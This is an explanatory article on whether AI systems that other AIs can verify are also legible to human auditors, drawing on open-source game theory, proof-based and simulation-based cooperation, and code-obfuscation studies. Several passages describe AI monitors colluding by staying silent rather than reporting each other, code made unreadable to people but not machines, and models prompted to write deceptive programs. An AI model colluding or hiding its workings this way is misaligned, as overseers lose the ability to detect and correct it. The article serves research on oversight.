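# AI legibility to other AIs and to human overseers

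## Why one AI would open itself to another

AI legibility is the degree to which a person or another AI can read or check an AI system. Most work on the subject is about legibility to people, such as engineers who want to know why a model behaves as it does or auditors who want to know whether it is safe. A smaller body of work, with roots in game theory and logic, is about legibility to other AIs. Two AI systems with different goals could often both do better if each could establish what the other will do, so each has a reason to open itself to inspection. Anyone who has to supervise a system that other AIs can inspect needs to know whether people can inspect it too.

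### The quota deal

Suppose that two AI agents, A and B, work for different companies and share a computing budget. Each promises the other to take at most half of it. A human auditor, H, sees everything that passes between them. If both agents keep the promise, each scores 3. If only one cheats, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. If both cheat, they get in each other's way and each scores 1.

| A's score, B's score | B keeps | B cheats |
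|---|---|---|
| A keeps | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A cheats | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the agreement, A gets 5 by cheating and 3 by keeping it. If B cheats, A gets 1 by cheating and 0 by keeping it. A therefore does better by cheating whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Two sensible agents will both cheat and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping the agreement. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) used the same four payoffs in a version where language models write programs to play the game.

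Talking first does not help much, because A can send the message "I will take half" just as easily when it is false. People in this position rely on courts, on reputations, and on the fact that a cheat has a body and an address. These deter an agent less if it can copy itself to another machine.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) proves a precise version of this point. In its model, each player submits a program, and each program receives some information about the other before it acts. A player can cheat undetectably if, for any program it might submit and any action it might prefer, there is another program that takes that action and looks the same to the opponent. When both players can do this and neither randomises, the stable outcomes are exactly those of the ordinary game, in which neither program sees anything.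 For the quota deal, that means both agents cheat. The agents may still know a lot about each other, such as which company trained each one, but this doesn't help unless it bears on whether they will cheat.

Even an imperfect check can be enough. Suppose B inspects A before committing itself, keeps the deal if it finds nothing wrong, and catches a cheating A with probability q. If A cheats, it gets 1 when B catches it, because B then cheats too, and 5 when B doesn't, for an average of 5 − 4q. If A keeps its promise, it gets 3, as long as the inspection never mistakes an honest agent for a cheat. With these payoffs, A does better by keeping its promise when q is above one half. A has a motive to help with the inspection because B has no reason to keep its side of a deal with an agent it cannot inspect.

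### What B can check and what H can understand

Here, a system is *legible* to a reader if that reader can read or check it. It is *verifiable* if someone can check a claim about it, even without understanding how it works. It is *interpretable* if a person can understand how it produces its behaviour.

A claim about an AI can be verifiable even when the AI isn't interpretable. Suppose A is a large neural network with billions of numbers that nobody can follow, but every request it makes for computing time goes through a ten-line program that refuses anything above half the budget. B and H can both verify that no larger request gets through, though neither learns why the network makes the requests it does. The reverse is also possible. A might send H a short program with helpful comments, which H understands completely. But if H can't check that A actually runs this program, H can't verify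 that A will keep to half the budget.

A *specification* is the exact statement that someone sets out to prove about a system, and getting it right takes separate work. The blog of Dafny (2023), a programming language with a built-in prover, uses the example of a bank account with a balance and a deposit method that treats a negative deposit as a withdrawal. Depositing an amount and then withdrawing it should leave the balance unchanged, but the prover cannot establish this from the code as written, because it relies on a method's stated contract and ignores the body. One tempting fix is to add a line to the contract stating that the new balance equals the old balance plus the amount.

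The quota deal has a similar trap. The deal is that A never gets more than half. If the specification requires only that A never gets a request above half through the gate, A can satisfy it and still break the deal by opening a second account.

A *checker* is a program that confirms that a proof is valid without having to find the proof. The logic blog Mathematics and Computation (2016) describes the trusted core of such a program as something that takes a certificate and tests whether it is valid evidence for a given judgment. Work by Duclaux and colleagues shows how much a checker can reduce the reading needed to trust a proof. Their proofs run to about 159,000 lines of Lean, a proof assistant (software for writing proofs so that a checker can confirm every step). AI agents wrote most of those lines over about two months. The researchers designed the definitions and theorem statements themselves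 and took nothing else on trust from the agents, since Lean's checker goes over every theorem. A human reader still has to get the specification right, which is mostly the theorem statements and ten core definitions built on an existing logic library.

### Dai's argument that openness wins

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, has argued that competition will favour AIs that can open their goals to one another. Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008) starts with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they bear the costs of bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some deals because each side knows things the other does not. Merging avoids some of these losses but adds the cost of managers and staff who pursue their own ends. Dai suggested that merging might be much more attractive than trading for two AIs, because they could create a third AI to act for both. According to the AI theorist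 Eliezer Yudkowsky, people could not take part in this kind of deal.

Dai's 2019 post *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* describes two consequences of AIs being able to merge by combining their utility functions, the rules that score each outcome by how much an AI wants it. The first concerns law. The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that machines would keep the peace among themselves with the same laws that protect human property. Dai wrote that AIs that can merge would have no reason to use laws for this, so preserving today's legal institutions in that hope would likely be futile. The second is that if coordination is a large part of what makes an AI competitive, a safety method that removes the ability to coordinate puts the AI at a disadvantage. Dai's example was corrigibility, which means letting people shut an AI down or change how it works. A corrigible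 AI could seemingly not merge with one that is not corrigible or is corrigible in a different way.

An AI can merge with another only if its partner can find its goals. A critic in the discussion of the post objected that an AI's goals might be encoded in a neural network in a form that is hard to write down. Dai answered that it would be enough to isolate the part of the network that encodes them. Even if some AIs have goals too entangled with the rest of the network to isolate, there should be others, nearly as intelligent, whose goals are separable. Those AIs could merge, and better coordination would let them outcompete the rest. The argument holds even if some designers don't care about openness, as long as others build separable systems and competition is strong enough for the advantage to matter.

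The argument depends on the phrase "nearly as intelligent". Dai saw no reason why such AIs would not exist, which is weaker than having a reason to think they would. Goals may become harder to separate as systems become more capable, in which case separable designs would lose in ability what they gain in coordination. Another participant doubted that cooperation wins competitions at all, since evolution also favours organisms that take the benefits of cooperation without contributing. Dai replied that the argument concerns only cooperation with some mechanism that makes it mutual. That seems fair, but it means that AIs gain the advantage only once they already have a way to check each other.

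Jonathan Paulson raised a blunter objection in February 2023, in *why should we expect ais to coordinate well*. Paulson wrote that AIs may well not have explicit utility functions, and compared AIs reading each other's source code to people coordinating by looking at each other's MRI scans. A scan can be accurate and still not show whether someone will keep a promise. A neural network's source code, in the usual sense, is short and uninformative, because nearly everything of interest is in the learned numbers. AIs would need much better interpretability tools to read each other this way. The objection still has force in late 2026. Duclaux and colleagues use small hand-specified programs as players, and say that the gap between these and large neural networks remains to be addressed.

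Dai replied to Paulson that AIs that improve themselves are likely to end up with explicit values, because these protect against drift and manipulation and make coordination easier. Dai added that AIs without explicit values could still negotiate and jointly build a successor whose values are a compromise. Donald Hobson's suggestion in the same thread is more directly relevant to H. He suggested that values held implicitly in big matrices can still be combined by having each network score a situation and adding the scores.

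If that works, two AIs could pool their goals without anyone, including the AIs, understanding what those goals are. Simply adding the two networks' scores wouldn't be enough, because a network whose scores were a thousand times larger would swamp the other. The parties need a way to weight the scores, and Dai thought this would probably require looking inside the networks. But an inspection could reveal enough to set the weights without producing anything close to an account that a person could read. Even if Dai is right about selection, it favours goals that a partner can locate and combine, and H's ability to understand them would be a by-product at best.

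### Which reader?

In a 2012 online exchange, one participant remarked that an agent that wants to cooperate, or to make a credible threat, will prefer to arrange its code so that others can easily prove things about it. Another raised a difficulty that the selection argument leaves out, which is that no method can predict every program. For any supposed predictor, someone can write a program that asks for the prediction about itself and then does the opposite. The reply was that an agent does not need to handle every program. It can deal with those it can reason about and leave the others alone.

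A harder problem is that an agent that wants to make itself easier to inspect must first know which algorithm will inspect it, because code that is readable to one algorithm may be unreadable to another. Each rewrite may also remove some of the agent's abilities, so an agent A that has rewritten itself for agent B might no longer be able to do the same for a third agent.

The participants found a partial solution that doesn't require A to rewrite all of itself. A and B can explain to each other how they read code. A then writes a small routine that B can read, follows it for this one deal, and drops it when the deal ends or something unexpected happens. One participant worried that a bug in the routine would give B something to exploit, but the scheme looks workable for the quota deal. The scheme also doesn't account for H. If B reads ordinary Python, H probably can too, but if B does better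 with a dense encoding that no person would write, A has no reason of its own to offer anything else.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner expect the programs that agents exchange to suit both human oversight and automated analysis, which is reasonable for ordinary source code. But one of their experiments shows how easily a program could become hard for humans to read while remaining readable to machines. They took 239 Python strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked language models whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. In the hardest version, they deleted the comments and replaced every name with a meaningless string. This kept the logic the same but removed nearly everything that helps a human reader see what a line is for.

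The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, went from 87.6% correct on the original programs to 84.2% on the scrambled ones. Qwen 2.5 Coder, an open model answering without step-by-step reasoning, fell from 68.5% to 49.8%, which is about chance. So the legibility of the scrambled programs depended on which model read them. The test has no figure for people, but programmers rely heavily on names. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have come out since, while people's ability to read code has not improved at the same rate.

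### Two expectations

Some expect designs that AIs can check to be cleaner, and therefore readable by people. The software engineer Edward Z. Yang argued in *Why verification results in higher quality code* (ezyang, 2012) that proving things about a program is so hard that the program must first be reduced to its simplest form, and that code simple enough for a computer to understand is also simple enough for a person.

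The opposite view is that only machines will be able to check these designs. An automated checker doesn't need comments, meaningful names or an elegant argument, so two AIs seeking a deal will use whatever format takes the least effort. H will then have a valid certificate about a system that nobody can explain.

Yang's practical evidence came from Bedrock, a system for building verified programs that handle memory directly. Bedrock depended on separation logic, which lets programmers treat two regions of memory as disjoint and reason about each alone. Proofs were easier when components were independent, so programmers had to untangle their code, as a human reader would have asked them to do anyway. But Yang concedes that this result isn't guaranteed, because any correct code has a proof of its correctness, however horrible the code is. In a comment on the post, Neel Krishnaswami described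 a good design that was hard to specify cleanly, a database library that reuses its connections while letting each user act as if theirs were the only one.

Moreover, the push towards simplicity came from how much work it took people to write the proofs. AI agents can now write most of 159,000 lines of Lean in two months, so proofs are starting to take people less work, and writing a long, ugly proof about a tangled program may be easier than untangling the program.

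## Programs that read each other's source code

Very short programs that can read each other's full source code are a good test of whether agents that machines can check are also clear to people. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a game in which each player writes a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. The programs form a *program equilibrium* if no player gains by switching to a different one. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) calls the study of these games open-source game theory.

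In the quota deal, A and B would each submit a program that decides whether to cooperate, by keeping to half of the computing budget, or defect, by using more. Two programs that always defect are in equilibrium, as in the ordinary game, because neither player gains by changing only its own program. But letting programs read each other adds other equilibria, including some in which both players cooperate.

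### An exact copy

The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's text matches its own character for character and defects otherwise. If A and B both submit CliqueBot, each scores 3. If A submits anything else while B keeps CliqueBot, B's program defects and A scores at most 1.

H can follow all of this. A person needs no formal logic to see that two identical files will cooperate, and H can compare the files with ordinary software.

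CliqueBot is brittle. Levine (2026) notes in the survey *Math for AI Safety* that it does not cooperate with a partner that behaves identically but is written in another programming language or formatted differently, even if the only difference is an extra space. Two companies that build their agents separately would have to agree on identical source code in advance, and an update to either agent would end the cooperation until the other company installed the same update.

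### Cooperating on a proof

A more robust program would consider what the other program does, regardless of how it is written. FairBot cooperates if and only if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. The proof must be in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which can describe programs because any text can be turned into a number.

FairBot cooperates only when it has found a proof that its partner will cooperate. As long as the axioms prove only true things about programs, the partner will cooperate too, so no program can take advantage of FairBot by defecting.

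When FairBot meets another FairBot, both cooperate, as Mihály Bárász and five colleagues proved in 2014. This result is much less obvious. A's program looks for a proof that B's program will cooperate, but B's program will cooperate only if it finds a proof that A's will, which depends on what A's program can prove about B's, and so on. No finite proof could contain an endless chain like this, so one might expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect.

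Their proof uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let C be the statement "both programs cooperate", and write □C for "C has a proof". By Löb's theorem, if the axioms prove □C → C ("if C has a proof, then C is true"), they also prove C.

Two FairBots meet this condition. If C had a proof, each program would find it, which would establish that the other would cooperate, and so each would cooperate, making C true. The axioms are strong enough to derive this from the programs' code, so they prove □C → C. By Löb's theorem, they also prove C. Both searches then find a proof, and both programs cooperate.

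This can look like getting something for nothing. Critch and colleagues break the argument behind the theorem into four steps:

1. Build a sentence Ψ that means "if Ψ has a proof, then both programs cooperate". Logicians have a standard method for building sentences that refer to themselves.
2. Suppose that Ψ has a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the axioms can also prove that Ψ has one. Together, these two facts yield a proof that both programs cooperate.
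3. If there is a proof that both programs cooperate, the programs find it and do so. A proof of Ψ would therefore lead to cooperation. That is exactly what Ψ means, so this reasoning is itself a proof of Ψ.
4. Ψ now has a proof, and a proof of Ψ leads to cooperation. Both programs therefore cooperate.

A's program only has to find a finite proof of what both programs will do, so it avoids the endless chain of tracing B's program tracing A's program.

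### What the length limit changes

FairBot can't run as described, because when there is no proof to find, its search never ends. Critch and colleagues study a version that gives up. They call it DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", and it also goes by the name DupocBot. In simplified code, it looks like this:

```
def DupocBot(k, other):
    if proof_exists(max_length = k,
                    claim = "other cooperates with DupocBot(k)"):
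        return "cooperate"
    else:
        return "defect"
```

The number k is the length of the longest proof that the program will check. With this limit, DupocBot always finishes, but it may defect against a partner that was going to cooperate, just because the proof was longer than k.

The limit matters just as much for CupodBot ("Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection"), the mirror image of DupocBot. Suppose CupodBot meets a program that always defects. With a limit of 10 characters, there is no room for a proof that the program will defect, so CupodBot cooperates and loses. With a limit of a billion characters, about 200,000 pages, it finds a proof and defects.

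Löb's theorem also needs a bounded version, since □C now has to mean "C has a proof of length at most k". Step 2 is the difficult part, because a proof that another proof exists is usually longer than that other proof and still has to fit within the limit. Critch and colleagues assumed that the extra length grows only in proportion to the length of the original proof. Duclaux and colleagues proved a looser bound, a polynomial of degree 16, for the specific proof system they used. This bound is enough because the argument applies step 2 only to proofs that are tiny compared with k. More than half of their Lean project, about 96,000 lines, is devoted to proving it.

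Two DupocBots cooperate whenever k is above some threshold. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the threshold exists but don't give its size, and Levine lists finding an explicit one as an open problem. A and B could therefore both submit DupocBots, choose too small a k, and cheat each other.

Searching for a proof also takes time. The simplest method tries every string of characters in alphabetical order, which takes exponentially longer as the length of the proof grows. Critch and colleagues point out that both programs could instead try the known proof of their own cooperation first, and would then finish in a tiny fraction of a second. A and B could prepare that proof in advance and give H a copy. But the proof has to fit the details of both programs, so the more freely each company designs its own agent, the more searching remains.

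### Predicting a few lines of code

H can tell for certain from DupocBot's code that A will never keep its promise to a partner that cheats, but it is much harder to tell whether A will keep its promise to B.

Over several presentations, Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what DupocBot does when it meets itself. After around five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95% guessed that the search would run out and the program would defect.

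CupodBot is misleading in the opposite direction. It gives its partner the benefit of the doubt and never cheats a partner that cooperates, so two CupodBots should get along. But a proof that they both defect would make them both defect, so Löb's theorem applies again, this time with a bad result. The program that looks friendlier does worse against its own kind:

| Programs | Outcome when k is large |
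|---|---|
| DupocBot and DupocBot | Both cooperate |
| CupodBot and CupodBot | Both defect |
| DupocBot and CupodBot | DupocBot defects, CupodBot cooperates |

The last row was an open problem until November 2026. Critch and colleagues expected DupocBot to defect and CupodBot to cooperate, but they saw a gap in the argument for this outcome. The argument is that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in DupocBot's code produces CupodBot, so the two must do opposite things when they meet, and DupocBot must be the one that defects because it never cooperates with a defector. The gap is that the swap does not change the proof checker that both programs use. If the checker represents cooperation as 0 and defection as 1, for example, a proof about one program could be slightly longer than the matching proof about the other, and the limit k could fall between the two lengths.

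Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by building a proof system that treats the two actions alike. Its axioms state that the actions are the numbers 0 and 1, without fixing which is which, so swapping the actions turns any valid proof into another of the same length. They also had to change how the system refers to programs, because the swap would leave a program's ordinary code number unchanged. With both changes, the tempting argument works for every k, and Lean has checked it. The result is for this proof system, and one that handles the two actions differently could in principle give another answer. In the quota deal, DupocBot would score 5 and CupodBot 0.

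The same project also found a mistake in an exercise that Critch and colleagues had labelled "easy". A program called DIMCID defects if it finds a proof of the statement "if I cooperate, the other program defects". The exercise asks what DIMCID does against a program that always cooperates. The answer given is that both cooperate, but DIMCID can defect even though the other program never does. In logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first half is false, so if DIMCID defects, the statement "if I cooperate, the other program defects" is true. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore give DIMCID the proof it needs to defect. By Löb's theorem again, DIMCID defects against every program once k is large enough.

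So three specialists in these programs misjudged one that is only a few lines long. An auditor could make the same kind of mistake where it does real harm. In the quota deal, H wants A and B to cooperate. Suppose instead that H has asked two AI systems to watch each other and report any misconduct. Duclaux and colleagues note that this is a Prisoner's Dilemma when each system is tempted to report the other, and that mutual cooperation then means collusion. An auditor who read two DupocBots and reasoned as most of those audiences did would expect the systems to report each other, but both would stay silent. Levine warns that AIs that are transparent to one another could collude in ways that people can't detect, and here H could miss the collusion even though all of the code is visible.

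A program can also be clear to a person but possibly not to another program. Duclaux and colleagues describe CupodTrollBot, which cooperates with everyone except an exact copy of CupodBot. A person can easily see that it will cooperate with DupocBot. But CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, and cooperates if it finds none. To predict this, DupocBot needs a proof of length at most k that a search through all proofs of length at most k will fail. Such a proof can exceed the limit, and whether this one does depends on an unsolved problem in logic. If it does, DupocBot defects against a partner that a person can see will cooperate. Nine of the 78 possible pairings among the twelve programs in Duclaux and colleagues' main catalogue are undecided for similar reasons.

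These cases are relevant to the argument that competition will favour openness. Critch and colleagues observe that DupocBot rewards partners whose cooperation is easy to verify, but not those written in "spaghetti code" that it can't analyse. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight kinds of program, in which the ones that scored well became more common. Every population ended up cooperating fully. In some, only DupocBot survived, but in most, two other cooperative programs survived with it.

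Selection here depends on whether a short enough proof of cooperation exists, which can differ from whether a person would expect cooperation. The proof that two DupocBots cooperate is fairly short, though nearly everyone in those audiences thought there wasn't one. CupodTrollBot's cooperation is obvious to a person but may have no proof short enough for DupocBot. Competition of this kind would make agents easier for DupocBot to check, and H would benefit only where those agents were also easier for people to understand.

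### Reading without names

Most agents will write ordinary code, and other agents will read it with a language model instead of searching for formal proofs. The test by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, in which models predict from a program's code whether it will cooperate, is closer to this situation. Scrambling every name lowered o4-mini's accuracy by only about three percentage points. When the comments were removed and only the class names (the labels on whole strategies, such as "TitForTat") were replaced, o4-mini scored 88.0%, compared with 87.6% on the original programs.

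Other models that reason before answering did about as well. DeepSeek-R1 scored 82.6% on the original programs, 84.2% without class names and 83.4% with everything scrambled. Qwen 2.5 Coder did sharply worse on scrambled code only when it had to answer at once. When it could work through the code step by step, it scored 83.0% on the original programs and 75.9% on the scrambled ones. Names seem to be mainly a shortcut that a model can mostly do without if it traces the logic. The programs averaged 76 lines. Randomness was a bigger obstacle than missing names, and the models were significantly less accurate on the 85 programs that make some choices at random.

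If B reads scrambled code almost as well as the original, B has little reason to require readable names from A, and losing them may hurt only H. Finding out how much would take studies of human readers.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, ran a similar test on people. They gave 50 computer science undergraduates functions of fewer than 15 lines, each with an input, and asked for the exact output. The students were right 40.5% of the time on the original code and 38.7% when the names were meaningless, a surprisingly small drop. The effect on time was clearer. Answers took 140 seconds on average with the original code and about a minute longer with the altered versions.

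The average combines opposite results from two programming languages. In JavaScript, accuracy fell from 43% to 21% when the names were removed. In Python it rose from 38% to 53%, perhaps because the original names had led students to guess. The Python figures are based on only 24 correct answers out of 64 with the names and 31 out of 59 without them, so some of the rise may be luck.

The study probably understates how much names help. The researchers replaced each function's name with a placeholder, even in the original code, because a name like "bubblesort" would give the answer away. An auditor reading a real program would normally have those names. The functions were also short enough to trace by hand, which H could not do with a large program.

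Other research suggests that names do matter to people. According to *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021), variable and function names often provide the main clues to what code is about. A review of the field, *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (2022), describes an experiment in which professional programmers searching for defects worked faster when names were whole words than when they were single letters or abbreviations. This fits the extra minute that the students needed. An extra minute matters little for one short function, but an auditor would spend it thousands of times on a large program.

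Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, gave the students' tasks to seven small language models, which allows a direct comparison. The table shows the best of these models, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a network), which is far smaller than a leading model:

| Version of the code | Students correct | Best small model correct |
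|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.5% | 63.8% |
| Meaningless names | 38.7% | 64.2% |
| Misleading names | 38.0% | 51.8% |

Neither the students nor the model lost much accuracy when the names became meaningless. The small model was already right far more often than the students on the original code. So readable names alone would not make H as good as B at predicting what a program does.

Misleading names hurt the model's performance much more than meaningless ones did, so an agent could try to fool B by giving harmful code innocent names. If other models behave like this one, B could easily defend against this by scrambling all the names before reading. H could do the same, but would then read more slowly.

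Le and colleagues also asked whether models and people find the same code hard. Results for the four models trained to reason step by step correlated moderately with the students' accuracy (0.30 to 0.47), while results for the other three showed almost no correlation. This gives weak support to the hope that code written to be easy for B will also be easier for H. Much of what made a task hard for one kind of reader did not make it hard for the other, and stronger models may find all programs of this size easy. In that case, B's preferences would not push A to write code that people find simple.

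### When the code is the whole policy

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner are hopeful about human oversight because they think agents in open-source games expose their entire strategy as code, which people can inspect and test in a way they can't with the numbers inside a neural network.

The claim holds when the code alone determines what the agent does. If A's requests for computing time depend only on a submitted program, H can read the program, run it on difficult cases and look for a proof that it never asks for more than half. H may still mispredict it, as with DupocBot, but H can study everything that determines A's behaviour.

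Reading source code fails if the program relies on something else to make the decision. A could submit one line of code that sends the situation to a neural network and returns the network's answer. H would understand that line but learn nothing about whether A will cheat.

It also fails over time if a network writes the program and can replace it, as in the study's games. Copies of the language model Kimi K2 played ten stages against each other. In each stage, both players wrote a new Python program, and the two programs played a game such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Before writing its next program, each model could read its opponent's program from the previous stage.

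While running, the programs used their opponent's code most in the first stage and much less in later ones, but the players kept responding to each other. Another language model, GPT-4o, compared each new program with the opponent's previous one and judged that only 9.9% of the strategies after the first stage had been developed independently. The adapting had moved from the running programs to the model that wrote them. An auditor who read the fourth program could work out how A would play the fourth stage, but the model would decide what to change for the fifth inside its network.

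In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time as the models settled on variations of tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move). In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, the programs grew more complex for most of the ten stages. These trends arose because simple programs worked well in the first game and the second rewarded more elaborate planning, not because of any aim to help human readers.

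Some of the models had instructions to deceive where it would help, including in how they presented their code. Only these models often wrote programs that GPT-4o judged to be designed mainly to mislead, but they did not score much higher than their opponents. Still, a person reading such a program would have to work out what it does and also ask why its author wrote it that way, which the code does not show.

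The terms of the quota deal could make the code worth reading again. A and B could agree that every request for computing time must go through the submitted programs, that neither program may call a network to make the decision, and that any replacement must go to both B and H before it takes effect. H would then know what governs A's requests until the next replacement. But A could no longer use its full abilities to decide how much computing time to ask for. If those abilities are what made A valuable, its owner may prefer a deal that lets the network make the decision.

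## Deals based on test runs and similarity

If A's owner lets a neural network decide how much computing time to ask for, B has no short program to read and probably can't prove anything about the network. B may still be able to run A and see what it does, or may know that the same company trained them both. Either can be enough for a deal, though H would still have nothing to read.

### Running the other program

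The simplest idea is for B's program to run A's program and copy its move. This works if only B does it. If A's program also starts by running B's, each simulation starts another one inside it, and neither program ever reaches an answer.

Oesterheld, in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), got round this with a biased coin. Oesterheld's program cooperates outright with a small probability, ε, and otherwise runs the other program and copies it:

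```
def GroundedFairBot(other):
    if random() < epsilon:
        return "cooperate"
    else:
        return run(other, against = GroundedFairBot)
```

Suppose A and B both submit this program with ε = 0.05. One time in 20, B's program cooperates at once. Otherwise it simulates A's program, which also cooperates at once one time in 20 and otherwise simulates B's program, and so on. Eventually, some run in the chain cooperates without starting another simulation. Each earlier run then copies that move, back up to B's original program. Two of these programs therefore always cooperate and score 3 each. The chain averages 20 runs (1/ε), counting the first.

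If A always cheats instead, then 5% of the time B's program cooperates without checking what A does, and A scores 5. The other 95% of the time, B cheats back and A scores 1. A therefore averages 1.2, compared with 3 if it always cooperated. Occasional cheating also lowers A's average, to about 2.91 if A cheats one time in ten. This holds only while ε is small. With the quota deal's payoffs, occasional cheating raises A's average once ε is above one third.

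This program requires much less of its partner than DupocBot does. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it works on partners that are hard to interpret, such as large neural networks, where a proof may be infeasible. It treats partners that act the same in the same way, even if their code differs. B wouldn't even need A's code, just a copy of A that it could run without seeing inside. Oesterheld told Filan (2026) in *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that the program also cooperates with partners that search for proofs.

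H can read these few lines and see how B will respond to whatever A does. But when A is a neural network, the lines don't help H predict what A will do. H gets only a record of runs, each ending in "cooperate" or "defect".

A test run shows B what A does but not why. If every simulated A cooperates, A might be doing so because B would otherwise cheat back, or because A cooperates with everyone. B could distinguish these only by knowing what A would do if B cheated. Oesterheld told Filan that this is hard to determine, because a program produces only one action and the question is about an action it may never take. B could run A against another program that always cheats, but A can see that this program isn't B. B can keep the deal without knowing A's reason. Knowing the reason is more useful to H, because H also has to guess how A will treat its next partner.

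### Adding a third agent

Copying gets much harder when a third agent joins the deal, because each program must run two others. At ε = 0.05, every run starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the tenth generation has about 600 runs, and the process may never end. A program could avoid this by running just one partner, chosen at random, but then it might not be able to identify which player to punish. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, a simulated partner that cheats may only be punishing the third player for cheating first.

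One solution is to give all the programs the same list of random numbers. The position of the first number below ε determines how many rounds of simulation each program runs. Each program then runs the others on the same list with some of the first entries removed, so that all the simulations stop at the same point. Many of these runs are duplicates, so the programs have to store and reuse results to keep the average running time finite. With the shared list, the programs can sustain any set of average scores that the game allows, provided each player gets more than the lowest score the others could hold it to.

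If H supplied the list, H could replay every simulation and get the same moves, at least for programs that used no other source of randomness. That would give H a good audit trail, but it would cover only the moves.

Without a shared list of random numbers, some deals fail. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, three pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if they all cooperate. If the first pirate grabs, it gets 14, unless both of the others hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9. Suppose the first pirate grabs three-quarters of the time. The other two simulate it with their own random numbers, so what they see may differ from what it actually does. Each sees a grab at most three-quarters of the time, independently of the other. Often only one of them hires a lawyer, which isn't enough to stop the grab. The first pirate averages 10.75, or about 10.66 if the others respond by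 grabbing too. Either way it gets more than the 10 it would get by cooperating, so the deal to cooperate isn't stable.

Looking at more simulated rounds doesn't help, because the pirate can write its program to make the same move in all of them. Cooper and colleagues prove that unless the players share a source of randomness, no simulation-based method can sustain every deal that programs can sustain by comparing source code. The two-party quota deal doesn't have this problem, as the figure of 2.91 for occasional cheating shows.

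### A single number

Simulation requires B to have a copy of A that it can run. Having B's network take A's whole network as input would be harder still, since B would have to process a model at least as large as itself. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2022) instead gives each agent one number that measures how differently the two agents make the decision at hand. A mediator might supply the number, or the agents might roughly estimate it from knowing that they came from the same code base.

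In the simplest example, each player chooses only a threshold. It then sees a number, which is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. A player cooperates if its number is no higher than its threshold. The payoffs are the same as in the quota deal, except that a player who cheats alone scores 4 instead of 5.

If both players choose a threshold of 1, the gap is zero, the noise never takes the number above 1, and both always cooperate. Suppose A lowers its threshold to 0.75 to cheat more. The gap is now 0.25, and A cheats half the time. But B also sees the gap and cheats a quarter of the time. A's average payoff falls from 3 to 2.75, so A does better by staying similar to B.

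With the quota deal's payoffs, the same change would raise A's average to 3.125, so A would make it. This number therefore can't sustain the quota deal, but a better one can. The researchers prove that a suitable measure of difference can sustain any outcome in which each player gets at least what the other could hold it down to. The measure can be as crude as 0 when both players submit the agreed policies and 1 otherwise. If the number is always the same, it carries no information, and the players are playing the ordinary game.

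H learns even less from the number than from a test run. In the example, two agents with thresholds of 1 always cooperate, and two with thresholds of 0 always cheat, even against exact copies of themselves. Both pairs are stable and both have a gap of zero, so H would learn that A and B are alike but not whether they will cooperate or cheat.

H might learn more from how the developers trained the agents. When the researchers started two neural networks at random and trained each in turn to do well against the other, the networks generally ended up defecting. Partial cooperation appeared when the researchers first trained the networks to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against randomly generated policies. An auditor could see that step in the training records but not in the similarity number.

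### How much a partner has to know

Duclaux and colleagues built a general model of agents with partial knowledge of each other. B's program receives a list of the programs A might have submitted, with a probability for each, rather than A's actual code. If B knows exactly what A submitted, that program has probability 1. If B knows nothing, the list is the same whatever A submits.

In the model, the quota deal is unstable when both players have *undetectable deviations*, meaning each can change its move without changing what the other sees. Suppose A and B both cooperate, and A then switches to a lookalike that cheats. B's program receives the same list, so it still cooperates, and A's score rises from 3 to 5.

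Duclaux and colleagues tested how much information is enough by running experiments with eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. Mutual cooperation scored 2 and mutual defection 0. If only one program defected, it scored 3 and the other scored −1. Each program had a level of caution. At 0.8, for example, it cooperated only if its list assigned a probability of at least 80% to partners it would cooperate with.

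The researchers measured transparency as the share of a program's uncertainty about its partner's identity that the list removes on average, from 0 (none) to 1 (all), and varied it in steps of 0.01. They used two kinds of signal. A behavioural signal gave higher probability to programs that act like the real partner against the eight opponents. A code signal gave higher probability to programs whose code is structured like the real partner's, measured by how many edits would turn one into the other.

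The table shows the lowest transparency at which an equilibrium with full cooperation existed:

| Caution | Behavioural signal | Code signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Duclaux and colleagues also repeated their population simulations at each level of transparency. At or above the threshold, every population ended up cooperating fully. Below it, nearly all populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges of low transparency where behavioural signals led to endless cycles with some cooperation.

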